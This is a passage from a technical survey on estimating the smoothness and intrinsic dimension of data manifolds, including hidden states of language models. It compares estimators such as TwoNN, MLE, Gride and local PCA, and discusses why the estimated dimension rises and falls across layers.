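Aamari and Levrard worked out how much each derivative helps in recovering a manifold from n sampled points. Their method fits a d-dimensional plane, plus polynomial terms up to degree k − 1, to the neighbours of each data point within a small radius h. The plane estimates the tangent space, the quadratic terms estimate the second fundamental form, and the fitted patches together estimate the manifold, although they need not join smoothly.

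The error in position is of order hᵏ, the size of the first term the polynomial leaves out. Over a distance h, this produces errors of order hᵏ⁻¹ in slope and hᵏ⁻² in curvature. Every neighbourhood must contain enough points for a fit, so h shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/d) by a logarithmic factor. The table shows the rates without that factor, and how many times more data is needed to halve each error on a 20-dimensional manifold.

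| Quantity | Error shrinks like | If C² | If C³ | If C⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the manifold | n^(−k/d) | 1,024 | 102 | 32 |
| Tangent spaces | n^(−(k−1)/d) | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 102 |
| Curvature | n^(−(k−2)/d) | No amount is enough | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

Under the C³ assumption, halving the errors on a 20-dimensional manifold takes about 100 times as many points for the manifold's position, 1,000 times as many for its tangent spaces and a million times as many for its curvature. On a two-dimensional manifold, it takes about 1.6, 2 and 4 times as many. The number of coordinates does not affect the rates.

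These are worst-case rates, and Aamari and Levrard prove that no method can improve on the exponents. If the manifold is only C², no method can estimate its curvature reliably in the worst case, however large the sample, because the curvature may change between sampled points. Without a minimum reach, the worst-case error in estimating a tangent space stays at or above half its maximum, however many points are sampled. This holds even on very smooth manifolds, because two sheets may pass so close together that no method can tell them apart from the data.

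The method allows noise that moves each point up to σ off the manifold, at right angles to it, but the rates in the table hold only if σ is no larger than about n^(−k/d). The noise must shrink as the sample grows, and in the C³ example each halving of the position error requires halving the noise. If σ is larger, about n^(−2/d), the method does no better on a C³ manifold than on a C² one, so it cannot estimate curvature at all. Better methods may exist, but with a fixed amount of noise even the theoretical lower limits on the error fall slowly. In 20 dimensions with k = 3, halving these limits takes about 200 times as many points for position, 2,900 times for tangent spaces and 8.4 million times for curvature.

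How much a third derivative helps also depends on the method. PCA on a small neighbourhood fits a plane without quadratic terms, so it gains less. Aamari and Levrard cite exponents between 1/d and 2/d for PCA estimates of tangent spaces on smoother manifolds, against 2/d for their own method on C³ manifolds. Bernas and colleagues use PCA to find tangent directions, so their procedure does not fully benefit from the smoothness they assume.

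All of these rates assume that d and k are known in advance and that the data are spread fairly evenly over the manifold, but neither assumption holds for an embedding table.

### Whether networks can produce smooth sets

A neural network alternates linear maps with an activation function, a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A network built from linear maps and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning it divides its input space into regions and acts on each region as a single linear map plus a constant.

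Such a network can turn a smooth set into one with corners. For example, applying ReLU to both coordinates of every point on the unit circle leaves the upper right quarter where it is. It collapses the upper left quarter onto the vertical axis, the lower right quarter onto the horizontal axis, and the lower left quarter onto the origin. The result is the outline of a quarter of a disc, with three right-angled corners. It is still a closed loop, and so a C⁰ manifold, but it isn't C¹.

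Many language models use smooth activations instead. GPT-2 and the Pythia models use GELU, which has derivatives of every order and multiplies each number x by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other operations in these models are smooth too, so the hidden states are a smooth function of the input vectors. This does not guarantee that the hidden states form a smooth manifold. The map that sends a number s to the point (s², s³) is smooth, but its image has a cusp at the origin, where the map's derivative is zero. The inputs to a language model also come from a finite table, and a smooth function cannot connect separate inputs.

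In practice, the two kinds of activation may be hard to tell apart. If a network multiplies its input by 100, applies GELU and divides the result by 100, the graph is infinitely smooth but looks like ReLU except very close to the origin, where it bends like a circle of radius about 0.018. A piecewise linear set can also come very close to a smooth one. A regular 100-sided polygon with its corners on a circle of radius 1 stays within 0.0005 of the circle. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, rely on this kind of approximation when they use ReLU networks to learn distributions on unions of smooth manifolds. The paper's error rates depend on the smoothness of those manifolds, even though the networks have kinks.

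At each input, the gradients of a classifier's predicted class probabilities span a small space of directions. Moving at right angles to that space leaves the predictions unchanged to first order. In *The Geometry of Manifold Learning*, Novelli, Tron and colleagues (2026) prove that in a ReLU classifier, for all but exceptional choices of weights, this space does not vary smoothly from input to input.

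The proof needs some care because a field of directions can be smooth even if the vectors used to define it are not. For example, a vector that is zero on the left half of a plane and has length 1 on the right half spans the same directions as one whose length grows smoothly from zero. But if the vector points horizontally on the left half and at 45 degrees to the horizontal on the right, no choice of lengths can remove the jump. Novelli and colleagues show that generic ReLU classifiers have jumps that cannot be removed in this way.

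The jumps all lie on a finite number of hyperplanes, which have zero volume. Setting the field to zero on these hyperplanes makes it smooth, and the input space then divides into smooth sheets of different dimensions. This division is called a singular foliation. Each point on the hyperplanes is its own sheet.

The theorem concerns the classifier's response to its inputs, not the shape of the data, so a dataset could lie on a sphere while the field has jumps across it. The theorem also does not cover language models with smooth activations.

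### Correlation and smoothness

In *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2025) study smoothness using a latent metric model, which does not involve networks. Each data vector has a hidden position z, such as the angle of an object on a turntable. Each coordinate of the vector is the value at z of its own random function, plus noise. In the turntable example, one such function gives the brightness of one pixel at every angle.

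The correlation function f(z, z′) is the expected product of the values at two positions, averaged over the coordinates. It determines a hidden manifold, with one point φ(z) for each position. The squared distance between two of its points is

‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = f(z, z) + f(z′, z′) − 2f(z, z′).

The data vectors are noisy random projections of this manifold, up to a change of scale. If f is continuous (C⁰) and no two positions have identical correlations with everything else, the map from positions to points on the manifold is continuous in both directions. The manifold then has the same dimension, as defined by charts, as the set of positions.

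The next order of smoothness involves two derivatives of f, one in each position. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy proved in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data* (2022), the first version of the paper, that if these mixed derivatives are continuous and form a positive-definite matrix, the map and its inverse are also differentiable. The matrix then determines the length of every path on the manifold. By the same reasoning, three continuous derivatives in each position, or six in total, would make the map C³.

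Two correlation functions on a line show how much smoothness matters. With f = exp(−(z − z′)²), positions 0.01 apart correspond to points about 0.014 apart. The total length over a unit interval is about 1.41 whether the interval is divided into 100 steps or 10,000. With f = exp(−|z − z′|), which has a corner at z = z′, positions 0.01 apart correspond to points about 0.14 apart. The total length is about 14 with 100 steps and 141 with 10,000, and it grows without limit as the steps shrink. This second curve is continuous but has no tangent anywhere.

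Roughness can also raise the dimension. Whiteley and colleagues cite an earlier result that if distances on the manifold are at most a constant times the hidden distance to the power α, then d hidden dimensions produce a set with Hausdorff dimension at most d/α. Hausdorff dimension describes how a set fills space at small scales. In the second example, α is ½ and the curve has a Hausdorff dimension of 2, the maximum this result allows.

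Photographs can be rough in the same way. If a dark square moves sideways by a distance h against a white background, the area that changes colour is proportional to h, and so is the squared distance between the two pictures. This matches the correlation function with a corner. For shifts smaller than a pixel, the edge pixels change gradually, so the curve of pictures is smoother. The smoothness of a set of images therefore depends on the scale at which one examines it.

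The model explains how smooth structure could arise, but it is harder to apply to language models. Its guarantee that PCA recovers the hidden manifold holds when the coordinate functions are independent and coordinates far outnumber data points. One of the paper's examples uses 72 photographs of a car with 110,592 pixels each, or 1,536 coordinates per data point. GPT-2's embedding table has 768 coordinates for 50,257 tokens, or about 0.015 per token. PCA may still work outside the guarantee, since Whiteley and colleagues found in simulations with three clusters that the error levelled off when data points outnumbered coordinates. Also, if the hidden positions are separate items, like the words in a vocabulary, the hidden manifold is a set of separate points and differentiability has no meaning.

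Wang (2025), in *Proposer of the vote of thanks to Whiteley et al*, a response for the Royal Statistical Society, asked whether aspects of the model can be tested empirically. The results on preserving distances require correlations to depend only on distance, and Wang also asked how well the model's geometric conclusions hold up when this is not true.

### Whether data could tell C² from C³

No finite dataset is enough to distinguish a C² manifold from a C³ one. The curve y = |x|³ is C² but not C³, while y = (x² + δ²)^(3/2) has derivatives of every order for any δ above zero. With δ = 0.001, the two curves stay within 0.000002 of each other between x = −1 and x = 1. As δ shrinks, their slopes and curvatures also converge everywhere. Their third derivatives still differ, but only within a distance of about δ from the origin. If the data contain any noise, a small enough δ makes samples from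 the two curves practically indistinguishable. The same smoothing works in higher dimensions.

A researcher could use data to test a numerical limit, such as curvature changing by no more than 5 per unit of distance. Aamari and Levrard assume such limits on every derivative up to order k. But the rate of change of curvature depends on third derivatives, and if the pattern of their exponents continues, the error in estimating it would shrink like n^(−(k−3)/d). With k = 3 the exponent is zero, so a researcher would have to assume a limit on the fourth derivative to measure the third. With k = 4, halving the error in 20 dimensions would still take about a million times as many points.

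The argument of Bernas and colleagues would lose little if it assumed a weaker condition than C³. They need the third derivative for their error terms and for their density calculation, which uses coordinates based on distances and directions along the manifold. Aamari and Levrard warn that on a Cᵏ manifold, the map from these coordinates to the manifold may have only k − 2 continuous derivatives, and the density calculation needs at least one. But the claim that normal displacement shrinks with the square of the distance t requires only a positive reach τ, since the displacement is then at most t²/(2τ). Data can contradict a stated minimum for τ, unlike the assumption that a third derivative exists.

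## How intrinsic dimension is estimated from distances between neighbours

Researchers need to know a manifold's dimension before they can measure its tangent directions or curvature. They usually have to estimate it from the data, and most methods use how the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. In *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods on 24 artificial datasets of known dimension. They stress that an estimate describes the distribution that produced the points, not the finite dataset itself. Estimating the dimension of an embedding table therefore requires assuming a distribution that its vectors were drawn from.

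### Counting neighbours

If data are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the share μ of the data within a small distance r of a point grows like rᵈ. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve, quadruples it on a two-dimensional surface, and multiplies it by about a million in 20 dimensions. The pointwise dimension introduced earlier measures this growth rate as the limit of log μ / log r as r shrinks to 0.

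That ratio is a poor estimate of the dimension at any radius large enough to contain data. For example, if the share is 10rᵈ, the ratio at r = 0.01 is d − 0.5 instead of d. Comparing the counts at two radii removes the constant factor. With 10 neighbours within distance 1 and 40 within distance 2, the estimated dimension is log(40/10) / log(2/1) = 2. Most of the methods below refine this comparison.

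### TwoNN

The TwoNN estimator uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Let ρ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. Suppose that, out to the second neighbour, the surface is flat and the data have constant density. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches to the second. The chance that it lies in the inner part of the ball, within 1/ρ of the full radius, is (1/ρ)ᵈ. This is also the chance that the ratio exceeds ρ, so

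probability that the ratio is at most ρ = 1 − ρ⁻ᵈ.

It follows that log ρ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/d, which gives the estimate

d ≈ 1 / (mean of log ρ over all the points).

If the density is nearly constant within each small ball, it cancels out of the ratio, so crowded and sparse regions can contribute to the same average.

If the mean of log ρ is 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically only about 5% farther away than the first. If errors in the distances lower the mean to 0.04, the estimate rises to 25. On a two-dimensional surface, where the mean is 0.5, the same error of 0.01 would move the estimate only from 2 to 2.04. In general, a small error in the mean changes the estimate by about d² times that error, where d is the dimension.

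Some researchers fit a line instead of taking the mean. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, plot −log(1 − F) against log ρ, where F is the share of points whose ratio is at most ρ. Under TwoNN's assumptions, the plot is a straight line through the origin with slope d. They leave out the largest 10% of the ratios to make the fit more robust. They use the estimates only to rank the layers of a language model, so that they can decide which layers should get more capacity.

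A single point's ratio gives a very imprecise estimate of the dimension, because the standard deviation of an exponential distribution equals its mean. Averaging over n points reduces the random error to about 1/√n of the estimate, which is 1.4% for 5,000 points and 14% for 50. TwoNN is therefore usually applied to a whole dataset, which requires assuming that the dimension is the same throughout. This assumption can fail under the local hypothesis, which allows the dimension to vary. For example, if half the points lie on 10-dimensional pieces and half on 50-dimensional ones, the mean of log ρ is (0.1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.06 and the estimate is 16.7, which is not the dimension near any point.

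### The maximum-likelihood estimator

Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) uses more neighbours and gives a separate estimate for each point. Let Tⱼ be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Schulte and Rügamer write the estimator with k neighbours as

d ≈ 1 / [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ], summing over j from 1 to k − 1.

The reasoning is the same as for TwoNN. Given the distance to the k-th neighbour, the other k − 1 neighbours are distributed uniformly at random inside the ball of that radius, and the logarithm of the ratio of the k-th distance to each of their distances has mean 1/d. The surface has to be flat, and the density constant, out to the k-th neighbour rather than just the second.

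Even when these assumptions hold, estimates for single points vary widely. According to Binnie and colleagues, replacing k − 1 by k − 2 in the formula removes its bias in large samples and gives a variance of d²/(k − 3). With 20 neighbours and a true dimension of 20, the standard deviation is about 5, so two tokens with estimates of 16 and 24 could have the same dimension. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 would take 103 neighbours, and the assumptions are less likely to hold across a neighbourhood that large.

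Averaging the estimates from many points reduces the random error, but a plain average can be too high. Each estimate is the inverse of an average, so an unusually small average produces a very large estimate. With the k − 1 version and three neighbours, the expected estimate is twice the true dimension. MacKay and Ghahramani proposed using the harmonic mean instead, which averages the inverses of the estimates and then inverts the result. In the survey's tests on 6-dimensional manifolds, this greatly improved the results for small k.

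### Gride

Gride generalises TwoNN by comparing the distances to two neighbours farther out, the n₁-th and the n₂-th. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, give the probability density of their ratio ρ as

d (ρᵈ − 1)^(n₂ − n₁ − 1) / [ρ^((n₂ − 1)d + 1) B(n₂ − n₁, n₁)],

where B is the beta function, which makes the total probability 1. The estimate is the value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2, the formula reduces to TwoNN's.

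Researchers often repeat the calculation at several scales. Schulte and Rügamer, for example, compare the second neighbour with the first, the fourth with the second, and so on up to the 64th with the 32nd. On a flat d-dimensional surface with constant density, doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the radius by about 2^(1/d), so every pair should give the same dimension. If the estimates change with distance, at least one assumption fails at some scale.

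Neighbours span a narrow range of distances in high dimensions. The 64th neighbour is about 8 times as far away as the first on a two-dimensional surface, but only about 23% farther in 20 dimensions. Using more distant neighbours helps mainly when noise dominates the shortest distances. On the survey's noise-free datasets, Gride performed best with the first and second neighbours in 72 of 96 cases.

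### Local PCA

Local PCA uses directions as well as distances. It applies PCA to the neighbours of a point and estimates the dimension as the number of directions with large variance. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the variance normal to the manifold falls faster than the variance tangent to it, so the two become easier to separate, provided that the data have no noise and enough points remain.

Local PCA estimates dimension by counting the directions in which a neighbourhood has large variance, so the estimate depends on the threshold for "large". One rule keeps every direction with more than 5% of the largest variance, another cuts off at the biggest drop in variance, and a third keeps directions with above-average variance. Binnie and colleagues compared eight such rules at their default settings, using neighbourhoods of 80 points. Estimates ranged from 1 to 20 on a flat 20-dimensional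 dataset, and from 11.1 to 23.3 on a curved 12-dimensional dataset in 72-dimensional space. Local PCA often did well in the survey's benchmark, mainly because the benchmark allowed the settings to be tuned to the known dimension.

Local PCA has some advantages over methods based on distances alone. It depends less on even density, and it can work at the edge of a manifold because neighbours on one side of a point still span the tangent space. However, an estimate from k neighbours cannot exceed k, so data with high intrinsic dimension require many neighbours, and the neighbourhoods that contain them may be too large to be flat.

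### Noise, bending, edges and uneven density

Noise raises the estimates at small scales because it moves points in every direction, including off the manifold. Suppose noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 affects each of 4,096 coordinates. It adds about 2 × 4,096 × 0.01² = 0.82 to every squared distance between points. If two neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.65 from a point, a typical pair on a two-dimensional surface, the noise increases these distances to about 1.35 and 1.88. Their ratio falls from 1.65 to 1.39, and the dimension it implies rises from 2 to 3. The same noise would raise the estimate much more if the neighbours were closer to the point.

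The effect of noise also depends on the number of extra coordinates. In the survey's tests, local PCA remained accurate when noise was added to a 10-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates, which has only one normal direction. On a 6-dimensional sphere in 11 coordinates, a small amount of noise made it greatly overestimate the dimension. Language model representations have thousands of coordinates, so the error could be much larger there. Outliers did little harm to most methods, because they affect only a few neighbourhoods.

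Curvature affects methods differently. If a neighbourhood is large enough to include a bend, local PCA can count it as an extra dimension. Binnie and colleagues sampled 10,000 points from a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and found that local PCA gave 3 instead of 2 more often as the neighbourhoods grew. The errors appeared first on the inner side, where the surface is saddle-shaped. The MLE, by contrast, became more accurate with larger neighbourhoods on the same surface.

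Whether the MLE overestimates or underestimates the dimension also depends on the manifold, so no single correction can fix the error for every manifold. In the survey's tests with 2,500 points and large neighbourhoods, it underestimated the dimension of a 6-dimensional sphere but overestimated that of the set of rotations of four-dimensional space, which is also 6-dimensional.

Near an edge, part of the ball around a point contains no data, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than rᵈ and the estimate is usually too low. In shapes such as balls and cubes, this problem gets worse as the dimension rises. The shell that makes up the outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 19% of the ball's volume in two dimensions, 88% in 20, and more than 99.9% in 70. The nearest neighbours in 20 dimensions are also far away, as the neighbourhood-size calculation showed, so almost every neighbourhood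 reaches the edge. Manifolds without an edge, such as spheres, don't have this problem.

Uneven density can bias the estimates even on a flat surface. Suppose the density of data on a plane falls in proportion to 1/r, where r is the distance from a point. The number of neighbours within r then grows like r instead of r², so the pointwise dimension there is 1, although the plane has dimension 2. The survey includes a 10-dimensional dataset with uneven density and varying curvature. With 5,000 points and the best settings, the MLE gave 7.3 and Gride 6.6. On a 10-dimensional cube, they gave 10.1 and 9.3.

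### Underestimation in high dimensions

Binnie and colleagues also tested the methods on cubes of increasing dimension. The table shows their average estimates from 5,000 points, using the settings that gave the closest estimates to the true dimension. A researcher working with real data could not choose the settings this way.

| True dimension | TwoNN | Gride | MLE | Local PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
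| 10 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 17 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 24 | 18.9 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| 70 | 41.7 | 41.8 | 43.2 | 55.2 |

Estimates improve slowly as the sample grows. On the 70-dimensional cube, increasing the sample from 625 points to 5,000 raised the MLE's estimate from 37.8 to 43.2. Estimates from repeated samples can also agree closely and still be inaccurate. On a flat 20-dimensional dataset, TwoNN gave an average of 15.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.27.

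Schulte and Rügamer found the same pattern at higher dimensions. They drew 5,000 points evenly from a ball, repeated this 20 times for each dimension, and applied TwoNN and the MLE with 20 neighbours. Both estimates fell further below the true dimension as it increased, and changing the number of neighbours did not remove the bias. They then fixed the true dimension at 50 and varied the number of coordinates, which barely changed the estimates. So the width of a model's representation space does not cause the underestimate in noise-free data.

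A low estimate is weak evidence for a low-dimensional manifold. If TwoNN gives 42 from 5,000 points, the true dimension may be 42 or 70. Even data that fills its whole space can get an estimate below that space's dimension. Schulte and Rügamer note that papers commonly treat the estimates as lower bounds, but noise and some kinds of curvature can push them above the true value.

### The HomID benchmark

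Tests on spheres and cubes may overstate how well the methods work. *HomID* (Das, Iosue and Albert, 2026) tested six methods on manifolds that look the same from every point but bend differently in different directions. Each point represents a mathematical object, such as a subspace of a larger space or a set of perpendicular unit vectors. The manifolds have no edges, and Das and colleagues sampled them evenly, which rules out boundary effects and uneven density as causes of error.

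TwoNN had the lowest average error, at 11.5% of the true dimension, followed by local PCA at 12.1% and the MLE at about 19%. The correlation integral, an older method that counts all pairs of points within a given distance, was off by 75.4%. The comparison did not include Gride. The methods almost always did worse on these manifolds than on spheres with the same dimensions and numbers of points. The exception was one of the two ways of writing subspaces as vectors.

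The benchmark also shows that a method that uses spheres to correct for underestimation can fail badly on data shaped differently. DANCo compares the distances and angles in the data with those in samples from spheres of known dimension. It was very accurate on the survey's cubes, giving between 69 and 71 for the 70-dimensional one with 5,000 points. In HomID, its average error was about 15% on four of the five types of manifold, but 547% on the fifth, whose points are ways of splitting a space into perpendicular subspaces.

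Das and colleagues suspect that uneven bending causes the errors, and show how it could mislead local PCA. On a sphere, the variances drop sharply after the last tangent direction. On one manifold of subspaces, the largest drop came elsewhere, so a rule that looks for the largest drop gave the wrong dimension. But they do not claim to have proved the cause. When they stretched the coordinates by random amounts, the estimates got worse for spheres but barely changed for most of the new manifolds.

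### An estimate does not show that a manifold exists

All of these methods assume that the data near a point lie on or close to a manifold, but none tests this. The second neighbour is never closer than the first, so TwoNN returns a positive number for any set of distinct points unless every point is equally far from its two nearest neighbours. Schulte and Rügamer obtained positive estimates even for the hidden states of language models, whose dimension in the strict sense is zero.

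An estimate of intrinsic dimension can look reasonable even where there is no manifold, such as at the crossing of two lines. The number of points within distance r of the crossing grows in proportion to r, just as on a single line, so counting neighbours gives a dimension of 1. Local PCA finds variation in two perpendicular directions, so it gives 2. Neither number is enough to identify the crossing as a singularity. The disagreement between them might be a reason to look more closely, but noise or curvature could also cause it.

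Where a line passes through a plane, the estimated dimension depends on the size of the neighbourhood. The number of neighbours within distance r of the intersection is roughly ar + br², where a and b depend on how densely the data cover the line and the plane. The first term dominates when r is small and the second when r is large, so the estimate rises from 1 to 2 as r grows. A bend in a smooth curve can cause the same rise in local PCA's estimate.

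TwoNN's straight-line plot is a partial check. A mixture of 10-dimensional and 50-dimensional pieces bends the plot, because the largest ratios come almost entirely from the 10-dimensional pieces. Dropping the largest 10% of the ratios removes part of this evidence. A straight plot also doesn't prove that the data lie on a manifold, because data on two crossing lines give a nearly straight plot, with only the few points near the crossing departing from it.

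Binnie and colleagues recommend using several estimators with a range of settings, alongside other measurements such as curvature. None of the methods they tested was satisfactory on curved datasets with more than six dimensions.

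## What dimension estimates have found, and whether they measure dimension

Researchers have estimated the dimension of neural networks' internal vectors since 2019, when Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to image classifiers layer by layer. The estimates rose over the early layers and fell towards the output, a profile that Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) call a hump in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*. Networks with a lower estimate in the last hidden layer tended to do better on new images. In 2021, Pope and colleagues studied the images themselves and found that even high-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, have an estimated dimension several orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension, and that datasets with higher estimates are harder to learn.

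In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues extended the layer-by-layer approach to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They mainly studied image and protein models, and tested only one language model, on one dataset. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) summarises Valeriani and colleagues' result as an early peak in estimated dimension, a valley and a less consistent second peak.

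### The rise and fall in language models

Cheng and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five language models, each with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words from each of three text collections and split them into batches of 10,000. They represented each sequence by the hidden state of its last token, because only that token can draw on all the others. They ran Gride at several scales and chose one at which the estimate was roughly stable.

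The estimates were on the order of 10. In four of the models, a phase of higher dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words of the text collections before cutting them into sequences, the estimates stayed low at every layer. Untrained models showed no peak either.

Within the peak, small classifiers trained on the hidden states reached or came close to their highest accuracy at spotting swapped or out-of-place words, while their accuracy at recovering the length of the input fell. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, an earlier peak went with better next-word prediction (a rank correlation of 0.65). The evidence linking a higher peak to better prediction was weaker (p = 0.09). Cheng and colleagues conclude that the model first forms an abstract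 analysis of the text at the peak. Valeriani and colleagues had placed this step in the valley after the peak, but they averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sequence instead of using only the last one.

Mabrok found similar profiles in six smaller models, using about 1,800 hidden states per layer, taken from every position in a sample of Wikipedia passages. The peaks below exclude the embedding layer.

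| Model | Width | Peak (TwoNN) | Peak (MLE) | Final layer (MLE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The TwoNN peaks barely change as the width goes from 768 to 2,048. Mabrok takes this as confirmation that the hidden states have a dimension far below the width. The peak values are less certain, because TwoNN underestimated the dimension of the test cubes by so much that a peak near 20 could come from a dimension in the mid-twenties or higher.

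Wang and colleagues measured two newer models, with 3.4 billion and 8 billion parameters, using 5,000 token vectors per layer. In the 8B model, the TwoNN estimate rose from 2.1 after the first layer to 15.0 after the ninth, then fell to 10.4 after the sixteenth and last. In the smaller model, it peaked at 14.1. This rise and fall across layers appeared early in training, but the peak did not grow steadily. In a separate training run of the 8B model, the peak was 13.0 after 2,000 steps, 14.3 after 4,000 and 12.8 after 20,000. By contrast, Cheng and colleagues had found that estimates for Pythia increased over training.

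Joshi and colleagues also found this rise and fall outside ordinary prose, in 28 models answering multiple-choice questions. It was clear in the output of each layer's feed-forward part and more gradual in the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Schulte and Rügamer accept that the estimated dimension rises but argue that the actual dimension cannot. Their argument depends on the layers being Lipschitz maps, meaning that for each layer there is some number L such that the layer never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of L. A linear layer that triples lengths in one direction and shrinks them in the rest has L = 3, and ReLU has L = 1.

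Suppose a layer with constant L sends the point x to the point y. Every data point within a distance ρ of x then lands within Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ and so reverses the inequality, gives

log ν(ball of radius Lρ around y) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(ball of radius ρ around x) / (log ρ + log L),

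where μ and ν are the distributions of the data before and after the layer. As ρ shrinks to 0, log ρ becomes so large and negative that the fixed term log L stops mattering. The left side then approaches the pointwise dimension at y, and the right side approaches the one at x. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it, and the same holds for every later layer.

A Lipschitz map can lower dimension, as when it flattens a sheet into a line, but it cannot raise it. A continuous map that isn't Lipschitz can. For example, a space-filling curve maps a line segment onto a whole square, but it has to stretch some tiny distances by arbitrarily large factors.

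Most parts of a network are Lipschitz, including linear layers, common activation functions and normalisation. Standard attention, which moves information between tokens, is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large, because no finite L holds for all of them. It is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, and Schulte and Rügamer restrict the theorem to such sets where necessary. This restriction matters little for language models, because sequences of a fixed length from a finite vocabulary give bounded inputs.

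The argument also works for data on several separate manifolds, because the pointwise dimension depends only on the data near a point. To test whether the rise came from mixing different kinds of images, Schulte and Rügamer estimated the dimension of single ImageNet categories in ResNet-34, an image classifier. The estimates still increased over the layers.

If the estimated dimension rises between layers but the true dimension never does, both the estimates and the comparison between layers are wrong. This is a more serious problem than the known tendency to underestimate high dimensions, because a method that always reported half the true value would still put the layers in the right order.

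### What the estimates might follow instead

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for the cause of the rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran Gride at six scales on the last hidden state of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The estimates increased most clearly in the early layers.

The distances to near and far neighbours also grew, by similar amounts in the early layers. Adding similar amounts to both distances brings their ratio closer to 1, which raises the estimate, as noise does.

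The models' width could not explain the change, since it is 4,096 at every layer. The angles between the vectors could not explain it either, since the average cosine similarity stayed near 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and near 0.8 in Pythia, apart from the last layer. The vectors got longer from layer to layer, in step with the neighbour distances, but length alone is not enough, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The expansion must therefore be stronger in some directions than in others.

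Schulte and Rügamer measured this with the von Neumann entropy of the hidden states. They centred the vectors, found the share pᵢ of the total variance along each principal direction, and computed −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If ten directions share the variance equally, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3. If one direction has 91% of the variance and nine others have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.5.

The entropy rose and fell across the layers much as the Gride estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer saw the same resemblance in image classifiers and vision transformers. They propose that the estimates reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions, and suggest that researchers report entropy alongside them.

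Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-II*, found similar evidence when they followed a vision transformer through 100 passes over its training images. TwoNN estimates increased and then levelled off, much like the effective rank, a measure derived from the same kind of entropy. The comparison is qualitative and covers only one network and 1,000 test images.

Entropy and dimension are still different quantities. Consider the closed curve

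(cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, …, cos 10θ, sin 10θ).

The curve is a smooth manifold of dimension 1, but its variance spreads equally over 20 directions, so its entropy is log 20, or about 3.0. The TwoNN estimate depends on the sample size. With 1,000 random points, neighbours lie close together along the curve and the estimate is near 1. With only 10 points, most pairs are roughly √20, or 4.5, apart, so the ratios of second- to first-neighbour distances are close to 1 and the estimate is much higher. An estimate can therefore reflect the linear spread rather than the true dimension when points are sparse, as they are in almost any practical sample from a 20-dimensional surface.

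### A rise at finite distances

The theorem describes the limit as the radius shrinks to zero, which no estimate reaches. Suppose the data have a size of about 1 and a layer has L = 10. Then log L is less than a tenth of |log ρ| only when the radius ρ is below 10⁻¹⁰. In 20 dimensions, a sample would need about 10²⁰⁰ points for a typical point to have a neighbour that close.

Estimators such as TwoNN also compare neighbour counts at two radii instead of computing the ratio in the theorem. The Lipschitz condition does not limit how that comparison can change at a finite radius.

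For example, if 100 points are spread over a flat ribbon 1 long and 0.0001 wide, a point's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away. That is fifty times the ribbon's width, so the points look as if they lie on a line and the estimate is close to 1. If a layer then multiplies the width by 10,000, the ribbon becomes a square and the estimate rises to nearly 2, because the width is no longer too small to detect. The layer is linear, so it is Lipschitz, and the manifold has dimension 2 both before and after.

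A rising profile is therefore compatible with the theorem. The early layers may stretch thin directions until they become visible at the distance between samples, which would also increase the entropy. But then part of the objection is right, because the estimate counts the directions visible at one scale and not the dimension of the underlying manifold. Falls in later layers are ambiguous for the same reason. The theorem allows the dimension to fall, but squeezing the square back into a ribbon would lower the estimate without changing the dimension.

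Schulte and Rügamer suggest using the theorem to reject any future estimator whose estimates increase across the layers of a Lipschitz network. This test is right for the zero-radius dimension, but it would also reject an estimator that correctly described the ribbon at the scale of the data.

### The last token is only part of the sequence

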